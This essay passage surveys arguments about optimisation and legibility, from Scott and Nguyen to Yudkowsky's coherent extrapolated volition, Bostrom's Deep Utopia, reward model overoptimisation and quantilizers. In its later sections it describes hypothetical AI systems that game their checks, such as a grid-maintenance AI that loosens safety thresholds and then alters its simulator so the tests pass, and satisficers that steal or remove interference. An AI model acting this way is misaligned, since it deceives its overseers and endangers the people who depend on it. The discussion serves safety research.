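That last condition is hard to meet. A Go player's results are easy to check, but one reader of the essay objected that nobody has a comparable record of being right about the safety of future AI. Kulveit answered that past research and arguments can serve as a record, although they are harder to check. In other fields such records exist, and they are unfavourable to the experts. Meehl's counsellors may have sensed things in their interviews that they could not put into words, but they still did not outperform a formula.

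Kulveit's argument also applies to machines. If people should trust a grandmaster's unexplained judgement because he wins, they have the same reason to trust a network that wins more often. His argument therefore supports letting good judges, human or artificial, work without a script, but not keeping AI out of a domain. Trained networks weaken Scott's case too. They can learn regularities that nobody has written down from enough recorded examples, so much metis may be learnable from outside.

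### Nguyen on metrics that replace values

Even if machines could learn everything that local people know, scoring might still harm some goods. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen found this in his own career. Mere Orthodoxy's *The Magpie 4 Metrics and the Loss of Values* quotes him as writing that his profession has a single list of the major philosophy departments, ranked by prestige. 99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts that nobody told him to care about the rankings, but everybody talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success meant climbing the list. After ten years he was so bored by his own writing that he nearly left philosophy. He then ignored the metrics and followed his curiosity, although doing so looked likely to ruin his career.

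Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where a person has rich, subtle and still developing values, an institution offers a simpler version, usually a number, and the simpler version takes over. His book *The Score*, published on 13 January 2026 according to Kirkus Reviews, applies the idea to journal rankings, language apps and step counters.

Value capture is harder to detect than a case of Goodhart's law. If Marta's Sunday score goes up while her Spanish gets no better, that is Goodhart's law, and she will be annoyed when a waiter in Madrid can't understand her. Under value capture, she cares about the score instead of her Spanish, so she no longer minds about the waiter. She would report being satisfied in a survey, and an AI system that learned her preferences from her behaviour would try to help her raise her score further.

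According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Score*, Nguyen argues that scoring systems in games and sports, including difficulty ratings in rock climbing, give players room to solve problems creatively, while institutional scores make policies rigid and distort values. One reason for the difference is presumably that a climber can adopt the aim of finishing a route for an afternoon, enjoy the movement and then drop the aim, whereas a young philosopher whose job depends on a ranking has to live with it all year.

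But rankings also do some good. Without a list of respected journals, a hiring committee may rely on recommendations from people it knows, which favours candidates with well-connected teachers. A graduate of an obscure department who has published in a highly ranked journal at least has some evidence of ability. Metrics can also improve people's values. A man who buys a step counter on his doctor's advice may discover that he loves walking. To call a change of values "capture", one has to judge that the old values were better. Nguyen could make that judgement about himself because he was bored and knew it. Someone who tells a contented saleswoman that her targets have captured her has much less basis for that judgement, and is close to choosing her values for her.

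When Nguyen considers whether people can stop playing somebody else's game, he writes, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Book Review*).

### Hildebrandt on the incomputable self

A profile that someone else keeps can also influence who a person becomes, even if she never sees it. Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, based a theory of privacy on this in "Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self" (2019). She starts from an older definition of privacy as freedom from unreasonable constraints on building one's identity. People build their identities partly by responding to what others expect of them. They can argue with a teacher who expects them to fail, or set out to prove her wrong, but they can't easily do either with a system whose predictions about them are hidden, even when those predictions determine which jobs or loans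 it offers them.

Hildebrandt uses "incomputable" to mean that the same person can be computed in many ways, and none of the results is the person. She does not mean that behaviour is unpredictable. Suppose a nurse missed three loan payments during a divorce and none in the ten years before. A model that predicts missed payments from two years of data will classify her as a bad risk, while one that predicts eventual repayment from ten years of data will classify her as a good one. Both may be accurate about what they predict. Somebody chose the data, the time span and the outcome, and the nurse has an interest in being able to question those choices.

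Hildebrandt therefore proposes what she calls agonistic machine learning, rather than a ban on machine learning. Developers would have to consider rival ways of modelling the same people, and those affected could contest the model. She also wants developers to fix a system's purpose in advance and keep to it. The nurse would be better able to understand the system, but she would still be legible to the bank. A lender could fairly reply that other borrowers pay for bad predictions through higher interest rates, so she can't insist on the most flattering model. The proposal would let her challenge the bank's model and give her some protection against a single past episode settling her future, but she may still be refused the loan.

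### Schmer-Galunder on leaving flourishing undefined

A system that shapes a whole society around one idea of a good life has wider effects than a bank's prediction about one nurse. In *Culture in the Code* (2026), Sonja Schmer-Galunder of the University of Florida grants that optimisation works well where "better" is unambiguous, as with shorter routes, lower error rates or better health outcomes. She objects to extending it to relationships, identity, care and human flourishing. She argues that AI developers assume that they can infer values from behaviour, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that any precisely defined value makes a suitable target. She wants them to study the social practices that give values their meaning.

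One of her examples against the first assumption is the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's account of gifts. The recipient owes something in return, but not at once, because reciprocating immediately would turn the gift into a transaction. A system that recorded only who gave what to whom might treat the delay as inefficiency and remove it.

Some of her other arguments are weaker. She retells Scott's forest as a catastrophe and concludes that optimising a complex system for a narrow metric destroys the conditions that sustain it, but the pines of Swaziland do not support that general lesson. She also argues that optimisation assumes more is always better, whereas courage, for example, is the right amount of risk for the occasion. But an objective can give moderation the highest score. If r is the amount of risk a person takes, on a scale from 0 to 10, the score 10 − (r − 3)² is highest at r =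 3, and a designer can let the 3 vary with the occasion. It is hard to know the right amount, but that is also true for people without computers.

Her most interesting claim is that optimisation can settle a question that ought to stay open. A civilisation that has optimised for one conception of flourishing has, she writes, "already decided what it means to be human". If a ministry in 1900 had written an index of flourishing for schoolchildren, it would probably have rewarded piety and obedience and given little weight to careers for girls. A machine able to maximise that index would have produced adults who scored well and thought the index sensible because the machine had taught them to.

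Schools in 1900 taught piety and obedience without any such machine. No society can raise children without favouring some ways of living over others, even if it does nothing. But those schools were not very effective. Pupils also heard from parents, novels, trade unions and one another, and many grew up to reject what their teachers had told them. A much more effective system would leave fewer people able to notice that its objective was wrong. A ministry could guard against this by putting the index to a vote every five years, which would help as long as voters had formed their views outside the system they were judging.

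Schmer-Galunder goes too far, however, when she writes that a friendship pursued for its social utility is no longer a friendship. Plenty of friendships begin at networking events, and some depend on calendar reminders. It would be hard, though, to call a relationship a friendship if one person were ready to replace the other whenever someone with a higher score turned up.

### Who gains when records are unclear

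All these arguments must account for people who suffer because nobody can see what is happening to them. Scott himself gives some of the best examples. Landlords in early modern Europe often took their rent in baskets of grain, and the size of the basket varied from place to place. A landlord could take more grain without changing the official rent by having a larger basket made, heaping it instead of levelling it, or having the grain poured from a height so that it packed down. In Lower Burma in the 1920s and 1930s, one landlord's rent basket was nicknamed "the cartbreaker". Unclear terms sometimes favoured the other side, and Scott cites evidence that tithe payments in France declined over a long period. But when French communities listed their grievances in 1789, many asked for a single standard of weights and measures so that their lords could not enlarge the bushel.

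Public health needs records even more. Scott notes that long before Edward Jenner's vaccine of 1796, people in several parts of the world used local knowledge to protect themselves against smallpox, deliberately infecting themselves with matter from mild cases. But to eradicate the disease, health workers in the 1960s and 1970s had to trace outbreaks and vaccinate the people around them, and in India they searched from house to house. A village that kept its cases private would have put neighbouring villages at risk.

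Officials can use the same kind of record to kill people. In May 1941, during the German occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office produced a map of where the city's Jews lived, with one dot for every ten people. Scott observes that the authorities could in principle have used such knowledge to feed the city's Jews as easily as to deport them. The danger of a register therefore depends on who holds it, and a register can outlast the government that compiled it. So a decent government has good reason not to record some things, such as religion, unless it has a specific need to.

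These arguments support a presumption that people may keep their own aims unscored and unfinished when they bear most of the consequences. They also support a rule that the operators of any system powerful enough to shape what people want should not treat those people's satisfaction as proof that the system chose well. Neither protection depends on people being hard to predict, so better AI would not remove either. The arguments do not justify a general right to be unreadable, which would protect landlords as well as tenants. Landlords, police forces and AI companies can't claim the presumption for the power they hold over others, and the people under that power often need records to challenge it.

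Family life is the difficult case, because it is intimate and gives some people power over others. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued in the 1980s that the law's respect for privacy at home had shielded men who abused women there. Many countries now leave families alone until a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports a concern, so they miss some abuse. An AI system that monitored every home would probably catch more of it, but parents might start to base their behaviour on how it would be assessed instead of on what their children need. Nobody knows how large either effect would be. The case for keeping such a system out would be much weaker if it prevented a great deal of violence and changed ordinary families very little.

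## 2004 to 2009: a superintelligence that leaves people to run their own lives

The planners in Scott's book did much of their harm because they knew too little about the forests and villages they reorganised. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the planner is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that understands people better than they understand themselves and tries to help them. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought that a carelessly built superintelligence would most likely kill everybody. In his view, choosing a good goal would matter only if researchers first learned to give such a system any goal reliably. But he also saw that a superintelligence could do exactly what well-meaning designers asked and still ruin people's lives.

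### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for that one. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The two can also differ for reasons other than a missing fact. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

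Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone at once. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those predicted wishes agree. A firm wish among 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild and confused one among 60%. The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, the AI should stop anyone from destroying cheesecakes but should not fill people's lives with them. The AI should leave options open where the answer depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made. This would matter a great deal if the philosopher Ruth Chang is right that some hard choices have no best answer until somebody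 commits to one.

A system like this could overrule Fred whenever it predicted that he would regret his choice. Yudkowsky did not think people should claim that power over one another. He thought that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept it, because people predict each other badly and like to interfere. He thought a superintelligence needed different precautions, since granting a fatal wish after a warning seemed to him little better than murder. That is reasonable if the predictions are good, but Fred can't check them, and checking would be hardest when the AI's view was furthest from his own.

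Yudkowsky was much stricter about what designers could add. He argued that anyone who programmed an AI with a few great moral principles would leave out most of what human beings care about. If people have hundreds of psychological drives and the designers include only ten, the AI will sacrifice the rest whenever that serves the ten, perhaps by restricting people's liberty to keep them safe. Marta's timetable dropped her friends in the same way. Yudkowsky also thought designers would make moral mistakes that only later generations could see. He expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself. He also asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared making a mistake. He would want them not to rely on their present convictions, so he thought he had to follow the same advice.

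He applied it to his own idea of a good future, which he called a "Nice Place to Live". There, the AI would set a small number of background rules and would not "optimize every detail of individual lives". These rules would be like the laws of nature, and he would have liked to replace the present one that people grow old and die. He thought people should be able to learn all the new rules in a reasonable time. He kept this idea out of the design because it was a guess, and because a rule is harder to remove once it is built in.

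For the same reason, Yudkowsky refused to guarantee individual liberty in advance. A questioner with libertarian views worried that the majority might coerce everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that a collective process could later decide to let each person go their own way, whereas a system built to serve separate individual wishes could never switch to a collective process. He admitted that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20% if most people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation. He suggested a possible safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the project.

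He guessed that people would want the AI to satisfice, giving civilisation "emergency first aid" without deciding its future. The AI would do this even if it could compute the best answer, whereas Simon's planners satisficed because they couldn't.

### Two ways to help too much

Yudkowsky thought such restraint would protect people's ability to live by their own strength. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), an essay in a series on what would make life worth living in a very good future, he describes this as being able to steer one's future and to see some connection between what one does and what happens. Ordinary helpers leave plenty of room for this, since even devoted parents can't predict or control their children's lives in detail, but a superintelligence might leave almost none.

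He warned that help can be so strong that a person's choices no longer affect the result, or that people can believe it is so reliable that they stop trying. Some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, for example, lose the motivation to do things they could still do.

A helper might try to avoid the second danger by pretending that it won't step in. Yudkowsky remarked that this had not worked very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the US central bank. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but he objected to that too, because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

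His main example concerns the first danger. An AI acts to ensure that you have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you only $250. You appear to have done 99.975% of the work. But if the AI had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million. A different AI gives everyone $1,000,000 and lets them keep whatever they earn as well.

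If you earn e dollars, the first AI leaves you with the larger of e and $1,000,000, while the second leaves you with e + $1,000,000.

| What you earn | Total with the AI that tops you up | Total with the AI that gives $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

If you earn $999,750, the second AI gives you 4,000 times as much as the first, yet it constrains you less, because every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer. With the first AI, your earnings make no difference to your total until they exceed $1 million.

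One could object that you already have the $250, and that's all you would have if you stopped working now. Yudkowsky's reply is that an AI that predicts excellently would have given you more if you were the sort of person who would stop. Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way about predictors, but the example doesn't need that reasoning. If the AI instead waited until the end of the year and then paid the difference, your effort below a million would be wasted in the same way, as it is for someone whose welfare benefit falls by a dollar for every dollar they earn.

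A third imagined AI also gives you $1,000,000, but only because it foresaw that you would earn $999,750 and wanted you to finish with exactly $1,999,750. The gift and the total are the same as with the second AI. But if you had been going to earn less, this AI would have given you more, so your work again makes no difference to the total. The value of help therefore depends partly on how the helper decides. Yudkowsky found this awkward, and had an imaginary sceptic ask how an AI is supposed to help someone who cares about the details of its algorithm. A reader of *Free to Optimize* suggested a simpler test, based on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. Researchers could in principle check that by running the AI on different cases.

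The unconditional gift does little to reduce the second danger. Someone given a million dollars for nothing may well stop working, as heirs to trust funds sometimes do. The gift is also expensive, since the first AI could top up 4,000 people like you for the same price. A guaranteed minimum constrains people much less if it is low, because a floor of $20,000 would fix the total only for people who would otherwise have less, and most of them would probably be glad of it.

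Yudkowsky was willing to let an AI achieve some things for people. He wrote that he wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured cancer, as long as somebody did.

### Better rules, and then no meddling

Yudkowsky's answer came from *stare decisis*, the legal principle that courts follow earlier decisions. He had thought of it as misplaced respect for the past, since later judges should know more, and no engineer would agree to be bound by old designs. Then he learned the usual justification, that people need to know how courts will treat them before they sign a contract or make a plan. On this view, the law gives people a predictable environment in which they can improve their own futures.

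Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence could help in the same way, by giving people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use, and not meddling beyond that. People pray to gods in the hope of an exception, but they know that gravity has no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build their aeroplanes accordingly. He offered this arrangement as a minimum standard for any other proposal.

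Precedent also shows a drawback of stability. One reader complained that a legal system with consistent rules repeats its mistakes. The US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains in 1896 and did not reject segregation in public schools until 1954. A world with fixed rules would need some way to change them, but the easier they were to change, the less people could rely on them.

**Good rules may be too complex to understand.** Yudkowsky gave modern legal systems a failing grade because nobody can know all the regulations. When a commenter on his essay proposed a tax code of about a page, one reader asked how it would define income. Another asked whether its rates applied only to income above each threshold, since otherwise a one-dollar raise to $40,000 would add $2,000 in tax. A different reader objected that rules about the things people care about are so complicated that applying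 them takes intelligence, which would leave people living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produces them. That works for a rule such as "nobody dies from a fall", which a child could understand however complicated the machinery behind it. It works much less well for a rule against humiliating people, because someone would have to judge whether a particular joke broke it.

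**Somebody has to choose the rules.** Yudkowsky described the superintelligence he hoped for in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), written during an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about the future of AI. It would set up better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and disappear when people no longer needed it. He repeated that he was barred from programming this in, and that the choice belonged to humanity's extrapolated wishes. Hanson replied that the designer would still be choosing the process for weighing everyone's wishes, and that many people would see the attempt to put it in charge of the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that a person who chooses to share out a pie is behaving much better than one who grabs the whole thing. That is a fair defence of his motives, but it does not answer Hanson's objection to taking control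 in the first place.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes the objection further in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He draws on the republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, even if that person never does. On this view, people under a friendly AI would be unfree in the way that pets are, even when their owners are kind. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, the philosopher Morgan Luck replies that this loss of freedom need not be bad if the AI gives people as much freedom as possible and interferes only for the right reasons. People normally guard against powerful institutions by keeping the ability to overrule them, as legislators can when they change a central bank's mandate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that reforming institutions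 would not solve the problem when the threat comes from the gap in ability between AI and people.

If a superintelligence disappeared permanently, it would no longer have power over anyone, but nobody could call it back to fix a bad rule. If it could return, people would depend on its continued restraint. Yudkowsky's proposal reduces interference in daily life but does not resolve this dilemma.

**A helper that holds back lets preventable harm happen.** The better rules could abolish ageing, disease and fatal accidents, which cause most deaths now. Betrayal, cruelty and bad decisions would remain, and the AI would foresee many of them. Help can be frequent and still predictable, which partly answers the objection. A fire brigade answers every call, yet people know what it will do and can plan around it. A world with stable rules could include a similar service for anyone who asked. But a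 small child with violent parents may not know how to ask, and it would be hard to justify leaving her there so that her parents could run their own lives.

### Purpose when nobody needs the work

Yudkowsky wanted people to keep tasks that really depended on them. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), from the same series, he criticised the Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's science-fiction novels. Its humans live in comfort for about four hundred years while artificial superintelligences called Minds run the ships and cities. The humans play complicated games, but the games have no lasting consequences, and a Mind could do any useful job better than they can. Yudkowsky compared them to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who are supposed to be the heroes even though the lion Aslan defeats the witch. He preferred to keep such Minds out of people's way while people grew more capable.

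In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), who had earlier written about the danger of AI, asks what people could live for if the superintelligences stayed. He imagines a "solved world" in which no practical task requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that the loss of jobs is the easier part of the problem, because people could learn to lead good lives of leisure. Bostrom is more concerned that self-improvement would become unnecessary too. Tiny machines could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and an AI could edit new skills into their brains.

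One of his answers is artificial purpose. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), he told Spencer Greenberg that golfers want to get a ball into 18 holes, but only by using a golf club, so carrying the ball to each hole would not achieve their goal. People in a solved world could likewise adopt goals that rule out asking an AI. People already walk to the top of Snowdon in Wales although a train goes there. The train doesn't spoil the walk for most of them, which suggests that an activity can keep its point even when there is an easier way to get the result.

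But nobody needs the walkers to reach the top, and some people want to be needed. Bostrom replies that other people can supply real purposes. If a friend wants you to do something yourself, and you care about what your friend wants, an AI can't do it for you. Greenberg gave the example of a wedding speech, which may disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it is. Traditions can work the same way, since robots performing a ritual might not count as keeping it alive. Bostrom also expects people to notice quieter values, such as honouring their ancestors, once urgent problems no longer take up their attention.

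These purposes are less secure than they look. If your friend invents a wish just to give you something to do, you may find it patronising, and Bostrom himself called the bare two-person version "a bit hokey". A grandson who really wants his grandmother to visit gives her a purpose, but she loses it if he comes to prefer an AI companion, and Bostrom accepts that such companions may become better company than most people.

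According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a solved world could not do. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough to make a life meaningful. Hammerton observes that Bostrom does not defend this view systematically against its rivals, or work out how much pleasure and beauty would make up for a loss of meaning.

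Bostrom's approach has one large advantage over asking a superintelligence to hold back, which is that no one has to go without help so that someone else can feel useful. A surgeon who loses her work to a better machine may miss it badly, and golf may be a poor substitute, but her patients should not have to accept a higher risk of dying so that she can keep operating. Writers took up the question of holding back again in 2025, when they argued over whether AI should leave some friction in people's lives.

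## 2015 to 2026: attempts to make AI systems optimise less

Yudkowsky's helper keeps out of people's lives because its goal requires it to. From about 2015, AI safety researchers explored another kind of restraint, for systems whose goal is probably wrong because their designers left something out or measured something badly. They looked for systems that would do less damage by searching less hard for the highest score.

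### Four ways a measure fails

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy in 1975, when Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four forms of the problem in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

The mildest form is regressional. Suppose half the variation in job applicants' test scores comes from ability and half from luck on the day. If both follow a bell curve, an applicant who scores 20 points above average can be expected to be only 10 points above average in ability. The employer will be a little disappointed but should still hire the top scorer.

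The extremal form appears when a search goes beyond the range in which the measure worked, as Dantzig's did when it reached 200 bouillon cubes a day. The causal form comes from mistaking a sign for a cause. Children with many books at home tend to do well at school, partly because educated parents buy books, so a ministry that sent novels to every household would probably increase the number of books much more than it improved marks. In the adversarial form, other people exploit the measure, as students do when they cheat on the SAT.

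Regressional error only makes results less impressive than they looked. When the error is extremal, causal or adversarial, optimising harder can waste effort or leave people worse off than they were before anyone started measuring.

### Objectives that leave something out

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that it is routinely impossible to put everything that matters into an AI's objective, for much the same reasons that employers and suppliers cannot write complete contracts. Nobody can foresee every situation, and covering even the foreseeable ones costs too much. They conclude that researchers should assume a permanent gap between what an AI pursues and what people want, and design for it.

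*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the harm an AI can do when its objective omits something people care about. In its model, people care about several features of the world and always prefer more of each. The features compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The AI maximises an objective that rises with some of the features and ignores at least one.

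If the AI settles on a final state, every feature omitted from its objective is at its lowest level. If one were higher, the AI could lower it slightly, put the freed resources into a feature the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that ranks posts for a website. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The last two are hard to measure, so the designers score the system on revenue and engagement alone. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that none of the four numbers can fall below zero.

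| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further on | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete objective works well at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and the site has diversity to spare. After the second row, every gain in the score makes the site worse. The last step adds only 0.14 to the score and removes 2 from the features the score leaves out.

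In this example the loss is modest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large under two further conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. The features must also compete for resources, because the AI gains nothing by reducing an omitted feature that takes up no resources it could use elsewhere.

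They also prove that two changes help. If the AI must hold every omitted feature at its starting level, any rise in its score is a real improvement, but it would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The other change is for people to keep revising the objective so that it always includes whatever they would most like a little more of. In the table's example, people would stop the ranking system at the second row or give it a new objective. Revising the objective works only if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

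### What happened when researchers increased the pressure

The same rise and fall appeared in experiments on language models. To train a language model on human judgements, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model until its answers get high scores from the reward model, which serve as a proxy for human approval.

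Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its ratings. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored the same answers with the large one. Both scores rose at first, but then the large model's score fell while the small model's kept rising.

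Let d measure how far the answers have moved from the original model's behaviour. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, the change in the large model's score fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

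The models in that experiment were tiny by current standards, but later studies found the problem elsewhere. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) saw a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and used the lowest score, which largely prevented over-optimisation in their tests. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that such groups helped but did not eliminate the problem, because all the models in a group could share a mistake.

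Developers also commonly penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2024) proved that this penalty can fail if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. The language model can then get a huge average score from a few vastly overrated answers, while its overall behaviour hardly changes and is no more useful than before. The reward models the researchers examined did not appear to make such errors.

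*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general result that supports limiting optimisation pressure. It considers an AI that pursues a fixed objective defined over outcomes. In one example, an AI maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its objective is to have few outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts part of the grid down, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent AI could not have done this, and would probably have left the grid much as it was.

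They prove that, under their conditions, a capable enough AI does worse than one acting at random unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The basic version of the proof unrealistically assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is, though a second version allows for groups of equally good outcomes. They also prove that for some objective and some intermediate amount of optimisation, the AI does better than the random one, even if the designers can convey very little, but the proof doesn't include a way to find that amount.

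### Why a satisficing AI may still maximise

The simplest way to reduce the pressure is to ask for less. Like Simon's satisficing planner, an AI could take the first option that is good enough. But a threshold excludes only the options below it. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to raise at least £1 million. A charity auction could meet that target, but so could stealing from a bank. The rule gives the AI no reason to prefer the auction, so its choice depends on which option it considers first.

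In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that nothing in the goal of a satisficer, an AI that aims only for a good enough result, stops it from turning itself into a maximiser. If its goal is to raise at least £1 million, a maximiser would achieve that too, and writing one may be easier than organising an auction to raise the money.

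The hospital could cap the objective instead, so that the AI gains nothing from a second million. But the AI can never be quite certain that it has raised the first. If it maximises the probability of success, it will keep recounting the money, guarding the account and removing anyone who might interfere, to raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. Bostrom made a similar argument about an AI told to manufacture a fixed number of paperclips, which pursues even this modest goal to extremes.

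### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016) that an AI choose partly at random. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which lists the plans somebody might ordinarily carry out and the probability of each. It ranks those plans by their score on the objective and keeps the top fraction, q. It then picks one at random, with plans that are more common in ordinary behaviour still more likely to be picked.

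Let p(a) be the ordinary probability of plan a. The quantilizer picks a with probability p(a)/q if the plan is in the top fraction and never picks it otherwise. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If h(a) is the harm that plan a does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × [p(a_1)·h(a_1) + p(a_2)·h(a_2) + …].

The sum in brackets is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. The designers don't need to know which plans are harmful, or how far the objective is from what they want, as long as they know ordinary behaviour is fairly safe. The enormous errors Kwa describes don't invalidate the bound, because a plan's score affects only whether it qualifies for selection.

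Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely ordinary plans, one of them is catastrophic, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the catastrophic plan if that plan is among them, and no chance otherwise. A maximiser always takes the top plan, so it is certain to pick the catastrophic one if an error in the objective ranks that plan first.

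If each of 100 independent choices carries at most a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| How the system chooses | Greatest risk per choice | Greatest risk over 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | about 63% |
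| Maximiser | certain | certain |

These figures are upper bounds. A quantilizer will be safer than the people it imitates if their worst plans also tend to score badly. But the bound alone does not justify letting a quantilizer make thousands of dangerous decisions.

The bound is also least helpful where people most want a powerful AI. If only one ordinary research plan in a billion would cure a cancer, q must be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to have a good chance of choosing it. The bound then allows up to a billion times the ordinary harm. With a q of 0.01, the AI would do about as well as a very good human researcher on a good day, which would still be useful if the AI were cheap.

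Impact penalties subtract points from an AI's score for changing the world, and they don't require a list of ordinary plans. In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2020, the designers give the AI a set of extra goals that it does not pursue. Before each action, the AI estimates how much the action would change its ability to achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing, and it loses points for any increase or decrease. A cleaning robot would lose points for smashing a vase, because it could no longer move the vase, and for taking control of the building's locks, because that would help it achieve almost any goal.

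In small simulated worlds, this penalty made the AI avoid several kinds of damage, even when the designers chose the extra goals at random. But some tasks, such as ending malaria, are worth doing because their effects are large, and a penalty strong enough to stop an AI from seizing a power station might also stop it from doing them.

### Setting a limit without knowing the breaking point

Someone must choose a setting for each of these methods, such as q or the size of the penalty. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI cannot work out in advance how much optimisation is safe, and should therefore accept a limit on principle.

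They argue that, contrary to common belief, training almost never produces a system that satisfies its objective, and they give three reasons. A network of finite size can only approximate the best solution, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and developers stop training before it has found the best settings. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. The system therefore ends up pursuing something that differs from their intention in ways they can't fully describe.

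This matters more when the errors are large compared with the real differences between options. For example, an AI might rate plans for reducing a city's pollution. The real benefits run from 0 to 10, but one plan in a million confuses the sensors and is rated 1,000. If the AI considers 1,000 plans, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding a misrated one, and it will normally choose something good. If it considers ten million, it will almost certainly find several misrated plans and choose one of them.

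If some plans had real benefits far larger than any sensor error, searching further would continue to help. Maier and colleagues call this case benign. In the weak version of Goodhart's law, extra optimisation eventually achieves nothing, and in the strong version it does harm. They consider the strong version a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves unspecified. To check which version applies, developers would need to compare the objective with what they really want, which they can't write down. They could apply the proposed limit by stopping training early, with a safety margin, or by capping the model's size.

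Calling the strong version the default is a judgement. The theorems behind it cover particular families of probability distributions, and the results of Kwa's tests of reward models were more reassuring. In practice, developers who don't know where the breaking point is can't be sure a given limit lies below it. They could be more confident of a very low limit, but it might rule out systems that would have discovered new medicines.

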